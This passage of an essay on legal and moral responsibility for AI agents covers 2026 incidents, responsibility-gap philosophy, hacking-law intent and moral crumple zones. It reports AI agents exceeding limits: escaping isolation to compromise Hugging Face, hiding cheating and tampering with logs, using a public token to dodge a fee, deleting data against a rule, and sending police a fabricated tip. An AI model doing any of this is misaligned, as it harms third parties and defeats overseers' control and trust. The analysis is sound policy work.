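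The Decoder reports that Anthropic at first classed these incidents as operational errors rather than alignment failures, blaming the setup and not the model's aims. It argued that Claude had reasonably mistaken the real systems for simulated ones. By September, the company had changed its view. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Claude's actions as misaligned, though narrow in scope. Its researchers had edited the record of one test to make it clearer that the target was real, and Claude Mythos 5 still attacked. The setup error therefore does not explain everything. A better-behaved model might have stopped as evidence mounted that the target was real, as one of the Claude models did.

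The next set of incidents came from ordinary work such as web searches and data analysis. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and reaching data behind a fee. In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it landed on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide. It wrote in the tip form that it might have information and recalled someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

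Anthropic had given Claude live internet access and a list of prohibitions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the list, which barred Claude from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. The list did not rule out submitting forms. Even without a list, a person would probably see that sending police a false murder tip is wrong. But the people who wrote the task had told a model to do things on random live pages, so it isn't surprising that it sent a form nobody wanted.

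The website marked the tip as spam and the police never received it, but they still reasonably objected. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the department's reminder that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators". Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police in the second week of October. The department called the delay "unacceptable".

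Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to "persistence", its word for Claude working around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot finish a task. This explanation fits some cases well, including one in which a researcher was using Claude Mythos 5 for a statistics project. The model took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the agency's database without paying the fee. The explanation doesn't fit the police tip well, because there was no restriction to work around. Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content in that case.

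The state agency's token resembles the one at PocketOS, except that the agency had no dealings with Anthropic and had never agreed to let Claude in. By leaving a working token in public view, the agency made access easier but did not authorise it. Under comparative fault, a court might give such an agency a small share of the fault, but this would be a poor reason for Anthropic to pay nothing.

Afterwards, Anthropic changed its training and switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. It conceded that alignment training alone was not yet enough. A Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), adds that Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some of the failures by stating the target, the permitted actions and the network limits more clearly. But the company expects vague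 tasks to be common in everyday use, so it does not want to depend on clear instructions.

### The strike on the school in Minab

The most serious of these incidents is also the one the public knows least about. In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, American forces used Maven, an AI-based targeting system from the software company Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), in Newsweek, describes press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

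The system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Until it does, outsiders cannot check what officers asked the system to do, what information they gave it, or how closely anyone reviewed the result.

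If Amodei is right about the final decision, the system was not authorized to strike anything. "Too much reliance on AI" is then a criticism of the people who relied on it, or of commanders who wanted targets faster than anyone could check them. The explanations can also all be true, because an officer with only a few minutes can accept an old record that a system presents with confidence.

Palantir's position is the opposite of the autonomy defence, because it says no evidence shows that its software was the cause. That may be correct, but Palantir is an interested party, and the evidence that could test its claim is not currently public.

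The table compares the incidents by the three limits. The last column is a judgement about practical prevention and does not settle legal fault.

| Incident | Had people forbidden the act? | Where did the access come from? | Who could have prevented it most directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS deletion | Yes, in general terms | A token that PocketOS had stored, with powers set by Railway | PocketOS and Railway |
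| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Outside the assigned task, and OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents | The agents obtained it through a service that OpenAI had connected | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's hacking tests | Claude's prompts said it had no internet access | A setup error by the evaluation partner | The partner and Anthropic |
| False police tip | Not explicitly | Live internet access from Anthropic | Anthropic |
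| Minab strike | Unknown | Unknown in detail | Unknown until the Pentagon publishes its findings |

### Ferguson's claim about audit trails

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he said he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools", meaning talk that makes them sound human. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, quotes his reasoning: "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody asks what to do about the tool. According to Brinsa, Ferguson also said that when AI companies had described a system as slipping out of human control, the audit trails (records of a system's instructions, permissions and actions) later showed it doing what people had told it to do.

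Ferguson's claim is wrong as a general claim about these incidents. The PocketOS agent had a rule against guessing and broke it. OpenAI's agents got around the controls meant to isolate them, and some wrote that they were probably out of bounds. OpenAI had published this a month before Ferguson spoke. The false police tip fits his claim better, since Claude was performing tasks on web pages as instructed and nobody had told it to leave forms alone.

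Ferguson could reply that OpenAI's agents were still doing as they were told, because OpenAI had told them to find the flags and everything they did was for that purpose. Anthropic makes a similar observation about its own hacking tests, in which Claude sometimes tried to stop but never took up any goal other than solving the exercises. But an employee who robs a bank to meet a sales target isn't following instructions in any useful sense. If following a goal by any means counts as doing what one is told, almost every agent always does what it is told, and an audit trail could never show otherwise.

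Ferguson doesn't need the factual claim, and it may hurt his case. If a company is responsible for its agent because the agent obeyed, then a log of flagrant disobedience, which PocketOS has, gives the company some excuse. A better reason to hold companies responsible is that people chose the model, connected it to other systems and decided what would stop it. That reason applies whether or not the agent followed its instructions. It is weakest for OpenAI, which had tried to withhold internet access, but OpenAI had still connected the service that the agents used, reduced the safeguards and restarted the tests.

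Zweifel-Keegan's case for keeping records is stronger. He expects companies to need logs showing who authorised a task, what permissions they granted and what limits they enforced. Without records, nobody outside OpenAI would know about the May sightings, or that the agents had written about acting without authority. But the company under suspicion usually holds the logs. Anthropic found three of its four hacking incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, and missed the fourth because that scan had left out a set of tests with internet access. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Outsiders mostly have to take Anthropic's word for this. Bot Mutiny quotes Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, who welcomed the disclosure after the October report but called for independent verification.

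The FTC may soon see some of these records. At the end of September, news outlets reported that it had opened an investigation. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the investigation covers OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a group that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. CNBC, quoted in Slashdot's *FTC Is Investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies Over Product Risks* (2026), reported that the agency was preparing requests for documents and testimony from executives.

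Ferguson's speech is not law, and his record suggests a narrower view of liability than the speech does. In 2024, as a commissioner, he opposed the FTC's case against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews. He argued that the maker of a product with lawful uses should be liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break the law. The FTC dropped its order against Rytr in December 2025. Under that approach, what OpenAI's staff knew in late May would matter a great deal. Consumer protection law may reach further than criminal hacking law, which generally requires intent.

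### Reporting autonomy and hiding behind it

Air Canada came closest to using its chatbot's independence as a reason not to pay. None of the organisations in the 2026 incidents is known to have made that argument to a court. The press did more than they did to encourage it. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) describes an agent that "breaks its leash" when "no human told it to", a description that omits whoever was responsible for controlling the agent.

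OpenAI and Anthropic both said that their models had done things no one intended, and both described the controls that had failed and what they would change. That is a fair way to report autonomy. A company that reported only the unintended behavior would be making an excuse. Engineers need to know when a model has ignored an instruction, and a legal rule that punished companies for saying so would mostly discourage them from disclosing it.

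A company can accept responsibility for repairs without accepting liability. CyberScoop quotes Anthropic's statement that it was approaching the fixes for its hacking tests "as if the responsibility were ours alone". With "as if", Anthropic stopped short of saying that it was solely responsible, and the sentence contains no promise to compensate anyone. Anthropic was following the engineering custom of the blameless postmortem, in which a team studies a failure without looking for a culprit. If a victim sued, Anthropic could still point to its partner's setup error, which would be an ordinary argument about shared fault of the kind that California's AB 316 allows.

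OpenAI and Anthropic could also take responsibility more easily because each was both developer and deployer. The same company was usually responsible whether an instruction, a permission or the model itself had failed. At PocketOS, four companies had a part in the loss. Crane's complaint about Cursor and Railway is closer to a demand for recourse than to an autonomy defence, since he wants to hold other companies responsible, not the agent. The car rental firms had no say in any of it, and they would probably first ask PocketOS to pay.

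Taking responsibility also includes telling the victim in time. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that, after the police tip became public, a White House group on AI warned companies it would not tolerate late notice or "a failure to take responsibility". Anthropic's account of the tip was candid, but for more than two months the police had no chance to look for the tip themselves.

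## The argument that no one is responsible

OpenAI and Anthropic reported acts that no one had intended, but both also discussed their own staff's mistakes. Some philosophers go much further and claim that when a machine learns and acts for itself, there may be nobody whom others can fairly hold responsible for the harm it causes. They call this a responsibility gap. Their argument offers defendants a respectable version of the autonomy defence, although the philosophers who developed it were not trying to excuse anyone.

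### Matthias's argument

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004). His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to act differently.
2. The makers and users of a learning machine can neither predict nor control some of its acts.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
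4. So nobody is responsible for those acts.

The first premise is common sense. Few people would blame a nurse who gave a patient the wrong drug because the factory had mislabelled the bottle, or a driver whose well-maintained brakes failed without warning.

The second premise depends on how learning machines work. In a conventional program, a bad result can usually be traced to a bad rule that a programmer wrote. A neural network has no such rule, because training adjusts a huge number of values until the outputs look right. A machine that keeps learning can also develop behaviour it did not have when it was sold. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns how to schedule its journeys and leaves an executive stranded on an upper floor. The makers could keep full control only by removing the learning, but the learning is why people buy such a lift.

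The models inside today's agents usually don't change while the agents work, but Matthias's argument still applies because an agent makes a new plan for each task. Nobody at the print shop or the software company had seen the plan that deleted the photographer's folders.

Matthias thought society could either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that its existing ideas of moral responsibility and legal liability do not cover them.

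### A weapon that nobody answers for

Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have made clear that they want to surrender. If a human pilot did this, a court could try the pilot for a war crime.

Sparrow asks who could be held responsible in place of a human pilot. If the programmers warned the army that the weapon could make choices nobody predicted, it seems unfair to blame them. The commander gave no order to bomb men who were surrendering, and the more the weapon decides for itself, the less the commander's orders determine what it does. The weapon cannot suffer, so Sparrow thinks nobody can punish it. He compares it to a child soldier, who is too young to bear full responsibility but independent enough that no adult controls every shot.

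He concludes that armies should not use such weapons, because fighting a war justly requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths. His argument is therefore dangerous for a defendant to use, since a company that says nobody could be responsible for its agent's acts has to explain why it deployed the agent.

John Danaher's *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016) is about people's desire to punish someone after a serious harm. As robots cause more of the harm, Danaher argues, people will want to punish the robot, which cannot deserve it, or its makers and users, who often won't deserve it. He calls this mismatch a retribution gap. He worries that the public will make scapegoats of innocent people or lose confidence in a legal system that punishes nobody, but he also sees an opportunity for reformers who want the law to put less emphasis on retribution.

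Danaher's point about psychology could be right even if Matthias is wrong. People might want to punish the robot while overlooking an executive who deserves the blame.

### Choosing an unpredictable machine

The premise about knowledge is too demanding if it requires people to foresee the particular act. A drunk driver does not know whether they will hit anyone, or whom, but they know enough to be responsible if they do. Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, made the same point about a tiger in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The owner didn't intend what the tiger did, but knew what it might do, and so is "responsible for not putting a lock on that cage". Nelson was not sure that current AI models are as bad as a tiger in an unlocked cage.

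Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers also supports this objection. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese warlord Thomas Lubanga of recruiting children and using them to fight. The judges didn't need to show that he controlled what each child did, because sending children to war was itself the crime.

The objection moves the blame back to the decision to deploy, but that decision may have been reasonable. Every driver knows they might kill someone, yet nobody thinks all driving is wrong. Likewise, a company that deploys an unpredictable agent is to blame only if the risk was too high or its precautions were too weak.

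Helen Nissenbaum had already explained in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) why people can see a gap in responsibility where there isn't one. She described four obstacles to accountability. So many people work on a system that each can blame the others, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. Engineers treat bugs as inevitable. Companies claim ownership of their software while disclaiming liability for it. And people blame the computer, which tends to end the discussion, as when a bank clerk says the computer made a mistake and the customer gives up.

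One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, some of them fatal. The software had errors, so blaming the computer would have been accurate, but it would have hidden most of what went wrong. The manufacturer had also removed hardware safety devices used in earlier models, and it was slow to believe the hospitals' reports.

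Nissenbaum describes obstacles to finding the people responsible, whereas Matthias argues that for some acts no one is responsible. In practice the two situations look alike at first. The PocketOS deletion could have passed for a responsibility gap on the first day, when the public story was about a rogue agent, but it looked much less like one after people asked about the token and the backups. Anyone who wants to claim a responsibility gap should first have to ask questions like these.

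### Control without steering

Matthias's premise about control is open to a similar reply. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich argues that a commander can control whether an autonomous weapon does harm without choosing its targets, because the commander decides whether to send it. He takes this as a step towards the more general view that superiors can be responsible because they are in command. Similarly, military law already holds that a commander who should have known that soldiers were about to commit crimes, and did nothing to stop them, can be guilty too.

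Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a standard for designers in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). A system should respond to the reasons that matter to the people in charge of it, and its behaviour should be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for it. A system can meet both conditions with nobody at the controls, and it can fail both while somebody watches a screen if that person has no idea what the system is likely to do.

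Supervision is often the weakest form of control, so the person nearest the machine can lack control even when the organisation has it. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports figures on the Hugging Face incident that Chris Painter, the president of METR, gave senators. OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them joined the shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. No employee could have read all that as it happened. An operator told to watch those agents could honestly say that they had no control, but OpenAI couldn't, because it had decided how many agents to launch, what to connect them to and when to stop.

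### Sharing responsibility and taking it on

So far "responsible" has mostly meant "to blame". Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) objects that holding someone responsible covers several practices, including asking for an explanation, criticising a person's character and imposing a sanction. He thinks these practices are flexible enough to cope with new technology, and that some of them can sensibly be aimed at a machine. For example, people can correct a machine or restrict what it does without believing that it feels guilty. Engineers do this after an incident, but the families of Sparrow's dead soldiers probably wouldn't call it holding someone responsible.

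A person can also accept responsibility in advance. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015) that a sufficiently senior person could agree, before the army deploys a weapon, to answer for whatever it does. A court or a journalist would then have a name, and the person named would have a strong reason to ask questions before signing. Signing would not make a careful general guilty, just as a mother who offers to serve her son's prison sentence is still innocent of his crime. It is easier to choose to answer for harm, and to pay for the damage, than to choose to deserve blame. Anthropic accepted responsibility in a similar way when it approached its repairs as if it were solely responsible.

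Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci separated these ideas in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They argue that AI can create four kinds of gap with different causes, so closing one may leave the others open. The examples here are not from the paper.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody who deserves blame or punishment | Everyone at the shop and the software company took care, and the agent deleted the folders anyway |
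| Moral accountability | Somebody who can explain and justify what happened to the people affected | The shop's owner cannot tell the photographer why the agent chose those folders |
| Public accountability | An official who can explain a public decision to citizens | A housing officer cannot say why a system rejected a family's application |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are willing and able to carry it out | Nobody at the shop thinks that checking the agent's permissions is their job |

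Matthias and Sparrow were mainly concerned with culpability. The other gaps are easier to close, because an organisation can keep records, train its staff and give somebody the job of checking permissions. These are also the gaps that allow accidents to happen. If nobody at the shop checks the permissions and the agent deletes the folders, there was a gap in active responsibility before the accident, but someone is probably still culpable for not assigning the job.

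### When everyone took care

The argument for a gap is strongest when no one is to blame under any of these replies. An example is the Law Commission's household robot, which injures an infant after an enormous number of safe tests. If the makers took every reasonable precaution, the parents followed the manual, and no similar robot had ever hurt anyone, then the decision to deploy it was reasonable, and asking Nissenbaum's questions would reveal no hidden bad decision.

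A sceptic can say that this is just an accident, and that nobody sees a responsibility gap when lightning kills a walker. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps: what is the problem?* (2022), Peter Königs challenges the pessimists to say exactly when a gap occurs and why anyone should worry about it.

The best answer is that, unlike lightning strikes, some things an AI agent does would be wrong if a human did them, such as lying to a customer or breaking into a computer. When an employee does one of these things, at least the employee is to blame, however careful the employer was. If the employer replaces the employee with an agent and is just as careful, the same act may leave nobody to blame. A manager who was slightly at fault when an employee did most of the wrong is no more at fault when a machine takes the employee's place. As agents take over more work, some acts that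 a person would once have been blamed for will count as accidents.

This seems right, so Matthias's conclusion is true of some cases, though perhaps fewer than he expected. For no one to be responsible, the developer must have tested the system properly, the deployer must have limited its access, and nobody can have ignored a warning. OpenAI fails the last condition because of what its staff saw in May. None of the well-documented incidents of 2026 is a clear example of a responsibility gap.

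Even if a gap of this kind exists, some philosophers question whether it is bad. Königs replies to two of the main worries, that gaps would have bad consequences and that they would make a war unjust. Danaher himself argued in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that a gap can sometimes be welcome. Where every option is terrible, leaving the choice to a machine may spare a person heavy blame that would do little good. But the same relief would tempt a company facing an unpleasant decision, such as whose insurance claims to reject.

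### Why the victim can still be paid

Matthias mistakenly treated moral responsibility and legal liability as inseparable. Even if nobody deserves blame for the infant's injury, a court can order somebody to pay for the treatment, because neither strict nor vicarious liability depends on blame. American courts have long applied strict liability to people who keep wild animals, so the owner of Nelson's tiger might have to pay damages even after buying an excellent lock.

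A rule of that kind can be fair even when no one is to blame. The person who keeps the tiger chose to expose the neighbours to it and gets any benefit of owning it. Similarly, the print shop benefits from using an agent that costs less than an employee.

A defendant who proves a responsibility gap has proved only that nobody deserves punishment. Under today's rules, the photographer could still go unpaid if the shop and the software company had both been careful. But courts and legislators chose those rules, and a statute could provide for compensation without first settling whether anyone was to blame.

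Payment has limits too. Nissenbaum wanted strict liability for some software, but she also wanted people to keep liability, which concerns the victim's need for compensation, separate from accountability, which concerns what somebody did. A company could pay the infant's family within a week and never find out why the robot moved. Payment also would not satisfy the wish to punish that Danaher describes.

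### Crimes that require intent

Criminal law is different, because serious offences usually require a guilty state of mind. If no human intended the act, there may be no defendant. This problem has arisen in the United States under the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in.

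The Act covers people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) cites Justice Department guidance that prosecutors must be ready to prove the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised, so carelessness is not enough. A blog post, *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, says "there's no such thing as negligently hacking someone", because even the offences aimed at careless damage begin with intentional access. Those offences cover somebody who breaks in on purpose and crashes the server by accident.

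On 30 September 2026 Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified about this to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri. Ohm suggested taking any of the long reports on the Hugging Face incident and replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". As Johnson quotes him, the result would read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

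The substitution changes so much because American courts can generally attribute employees' intent to their company when they commit a crime as part of their job and at least partly for the company's benefit. If 700 employees had broken into Hugging Face to do well on a test, prosecutors could have charged OpenAI as well as the employees. An AI agent is not an employee or a legal person, so there is no employee's intent to attribute to the company. Schneier worries that a company could escape civil liability by replacing staff with AI, and this problem is therefore more serious in criminal law.

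If the agents' own intent counted, there would be plenty of evidence of it. Liu reports Painter's testimony that the agents spent days trying to conceal their cheating and tried to interfere with logs. In a human trial, a prosecutor would use such conduct to show that the defendant knew they were doing wrong. The blog post cites an argument in the legal publication Above the Law that the models themselves had the intent the law requires, but rejects it because it would amount to treating the model as a person. Congress could avoid that difficulty by legislating that an agent's purpose counts as its deployer's, but then a careful deployer could be guilty of a serious crime through bad luck.

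Some lawyers think intent may be easier to prove next time. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted by Johnson, argues that only the first company could say it did not know its agents might do this. He thinks that after several incidents, another one is "at a minimum knowing". ABC News reported that Meta and Google had disclosed similar events by late September, so no large laboratory can call the risk unknown. This argument is very strong for negligence but less convincing under the CFAA, because knowing that agents sometimes break into computers is different from knowing that yours is breaking into this one. Leonard Bailey, who used to run the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not look to a CFAA charge under the present wording.

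The FBI does not seem eager to try. ABC News reports that FBI director Kash Patel told Congress the bureau should go after people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". That standard would exclude every laboratory known to have had an incident. Patel gave the example of a criminal who alters a lawful model. This is a fair reason to spare the original maker, but it has little to do with agents that hack someone during their own maker's tests.

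The same problem arises with offences other than hacking. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* ("scienter" is guilty knowledge) describes a hypothetical trading firm whose agent has learned from a copy of the federal statutes that predates 2010, when Congress explicitly outlawed spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders to move the price while intending to cancel them. The agent concludes that this is legal and does it often. A human trader who did the same could go to prison for up to ten years, but at this firm nobody acted knowingly, and at worst somebody was negligent for not noticing.

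### How far the gap extends

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, fears that an agent might do something for which a person could be prosecuted, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (quoted in Stanciuc). The Hugging Face incident seems to support his warning about criminal liability, but the warning applies to civil liability only in some cases, mainly those in which everyone was careful.

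Ohm's testimony supports that distinction. He listed routes to liability that do not depend on criminal intent: negligence and product liability under state law, and federal and state laws against unfair or deceptive practices. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that he praised judge-made law as flexible enough for new situations. But he told Liu that relying on existing law would produce "a lot of confusing case law" and that he would prefer a clear statute.

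LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, reports that Ohm also suggested amending the CFAA so that people could sue developers and deployers over an agent's cyberattack. The Act already lets some victims sue, but only over a violation of the Act, so they face the same problem with intent as prosecutors. The provision that lets them sue excludes claims for negligently designed software, which a developer would cite in its defense. Ohm also recommended strict liability for the most serious harms, such as death and severe injury.

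A California court may have to consider intent sooner. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under the state's own computer-access law. Liu reports that the group seeks an order to keep OpenAI and its agents out of other people's systems, but no damages. The main offences in California's statute also require a person to act knowingly, so the judge may have to decide whose knowledge counts. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

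### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October, the day after the hearing. In their news release, carried by Targeted News Service, they promised to make the operators and developers of AI agents liable for hacking. The bill's "operator" appears to be whoever puts the agent to work, which would usually be the deployer.

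A Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), gives the most detailed summary of the bill's terms. According to the report, the bill would amend the CFAA to make both operators and developers criminally and civilly liable. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that the agent was capable of hacking. The US and state attorneys general could bring cases.

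The bill would therefore solve the problem of intent by dropping the requirement that a human meant to break in. Developers would instead be liable if they failed to take reasonable care over a danger they should have recognised. That standard is close to negligence, which would be a big change for a crime that can lead to prison. Murphy has said that executives might go to jail. Roll Call, reporting Hawley's plans before the announcement, described the test as "reckless design", which is harder to prove because recklessness normally means seeing a risk and taking it anyway. The difference would decide many cases, because a developer who never thought about hacking might be negligent but could hardly be reckless.

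If a laboratory repeated OpenAI's July tests after the bill became law, it could not deny knowing that its agents could hack, since the tests exist to measure that ability. The case would be about safeguards, and evidence like the May sightings would be central. OpenAI could not be prosecuted under the new offence for what happened in July, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

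Deployers could avoid liability more easily, perhaps too easily. If an operator is liable only for what it actually knew, a company that never looks into what its agent can do is safer than one that investigates and finds a problem. Holding operators liable for what they should have known as well, as the bill reportedly does for developers, would remove that advantage.

Liu quotes Hawley summing up his view at the hearing as "if you break it, you pay for it". His bill is milder, because a developer with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing under it, even if its agent shut down a hospital. That is probably the right result for criminal punishment, since sending someone to prison requires blame and a careful developer is not to blame. The hospital would have to seek compensation under civil law.

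## Moral crumple zones: blame on the nearest human

Newspapers and prosecutors usually find someone to blame for what an autonomous machine does, even though philosophers may doubt that anyone is responsible. Often it is the person who was nearest the machine when it failed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a moral crumple zone if they had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), blaming the human protects the technology's reputation.

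Blaming the nearest human is the reverse of blaming the AI, yet both can protect the same organisation. After the print shop's agent deleted the photographer's folders, the owner could say that the agent did it by itself, or that a careless employee told it to make room. Both accounts leave out the fact that the owner gave the agent permission to delete files and kept no backup.

### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

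At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off part of the cooling system while trying to clear a clogged pipe. The reactor shut itself down, as designed. Then a relief valve opened to release pressure and jammed open, and cooling water drained out through it. Backup pipes could not replace the water because somebody had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier.

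No indicator in the control room showed that the backup valves were closed, and no gauge showed how much cooling water was left. The operators had to infer the amount from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

Within two weeks the Los Angeles Times ran a headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. The presidential commission that investigated found problems throughout the plant, but wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish points out that managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running. They had also told workers to test the valves in a way that saved time and money.

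Her second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The flight computer on an Airbus A330 normally overrides any movement of the controls that would stall the plane. On this flight, ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. Without those readings the autopilot could not work, and the plane switched to a mode that gave the pilots control without stall protection. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled.

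Every pilot learns to recover from a stall by pointing the nose down. But the nose was soon so high that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped announcing the stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but nobody had yet replaced the ones on this plane.

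In both accidents the automation handled the easy work, then failed in a rare and confusing situation and left people to take over. They had little practice, because the machine had been doing the job, and they had poor information and very little time. Their mistake came last, so it was easy to see. The rules for autopilots also shifted blame toward the pilot. According to Elish, regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so when a handover goes badly, the failure can only be attributed to the pilot.

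Elish does not claim that the operators made no mistakes, and she accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall. She studies public perception, not legal liability, and her evidence is mostly headlines and official reports, so she identifies a pattern without measuring how common it is. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, which gave patients overdoses that the press blamed on the computer. This was partly because the story came out almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. A moral crumple zone is most likely to form in the first days after a well-publicised accident, when reporters know an operator's name and a mistake but have no investigation to draw on.

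### The Uber crash in Tempe

Elish expected self-driving cars to create moral crumple zones, and her paper opens with a probable example. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car and was supposed to take over if the software failed. The day after the crash, the city's police chief told a newspaper that Uber was probably not at fault, though she did not rule out charges against the driver.

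The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, spent 20 months on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicyclist, and kept switching. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it never recognised that she was crossing the car's path. Uber had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Yet Uber used motorised dummies to train its safety drivers to expect such pedestrians, and the drivers told investigators that they met them routinely.

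The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, both in case the alarm was false and to give the driver time to take over. By then the car could not stop in time, and Uber had programmed it not to brake hard if that would only make a crash less severe. The Volvo's own emergency braking might have helped, but Uber had switched it off because its radar and Uber's interfered with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but a British research group got broadly similar results with a real car and a crash dummy.

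Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record what the software did. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two. A camera filmed each driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage. In the checks they made between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones and dismissed nine of them. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings.

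Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent about a third of the time looking down. Her lawyers said she was reading work messages on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. She had told investigators that she was using the car's tablet, but the tablet's records showed otherwise. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

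The investigators named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. They also called it a typical effect of "automation complacency", people's tendency to stop checking a system that nearly always works. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. According to research the NTSB cites, people are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare. A lone safety driver therefore becomes a weaker safeguard as the software improves.

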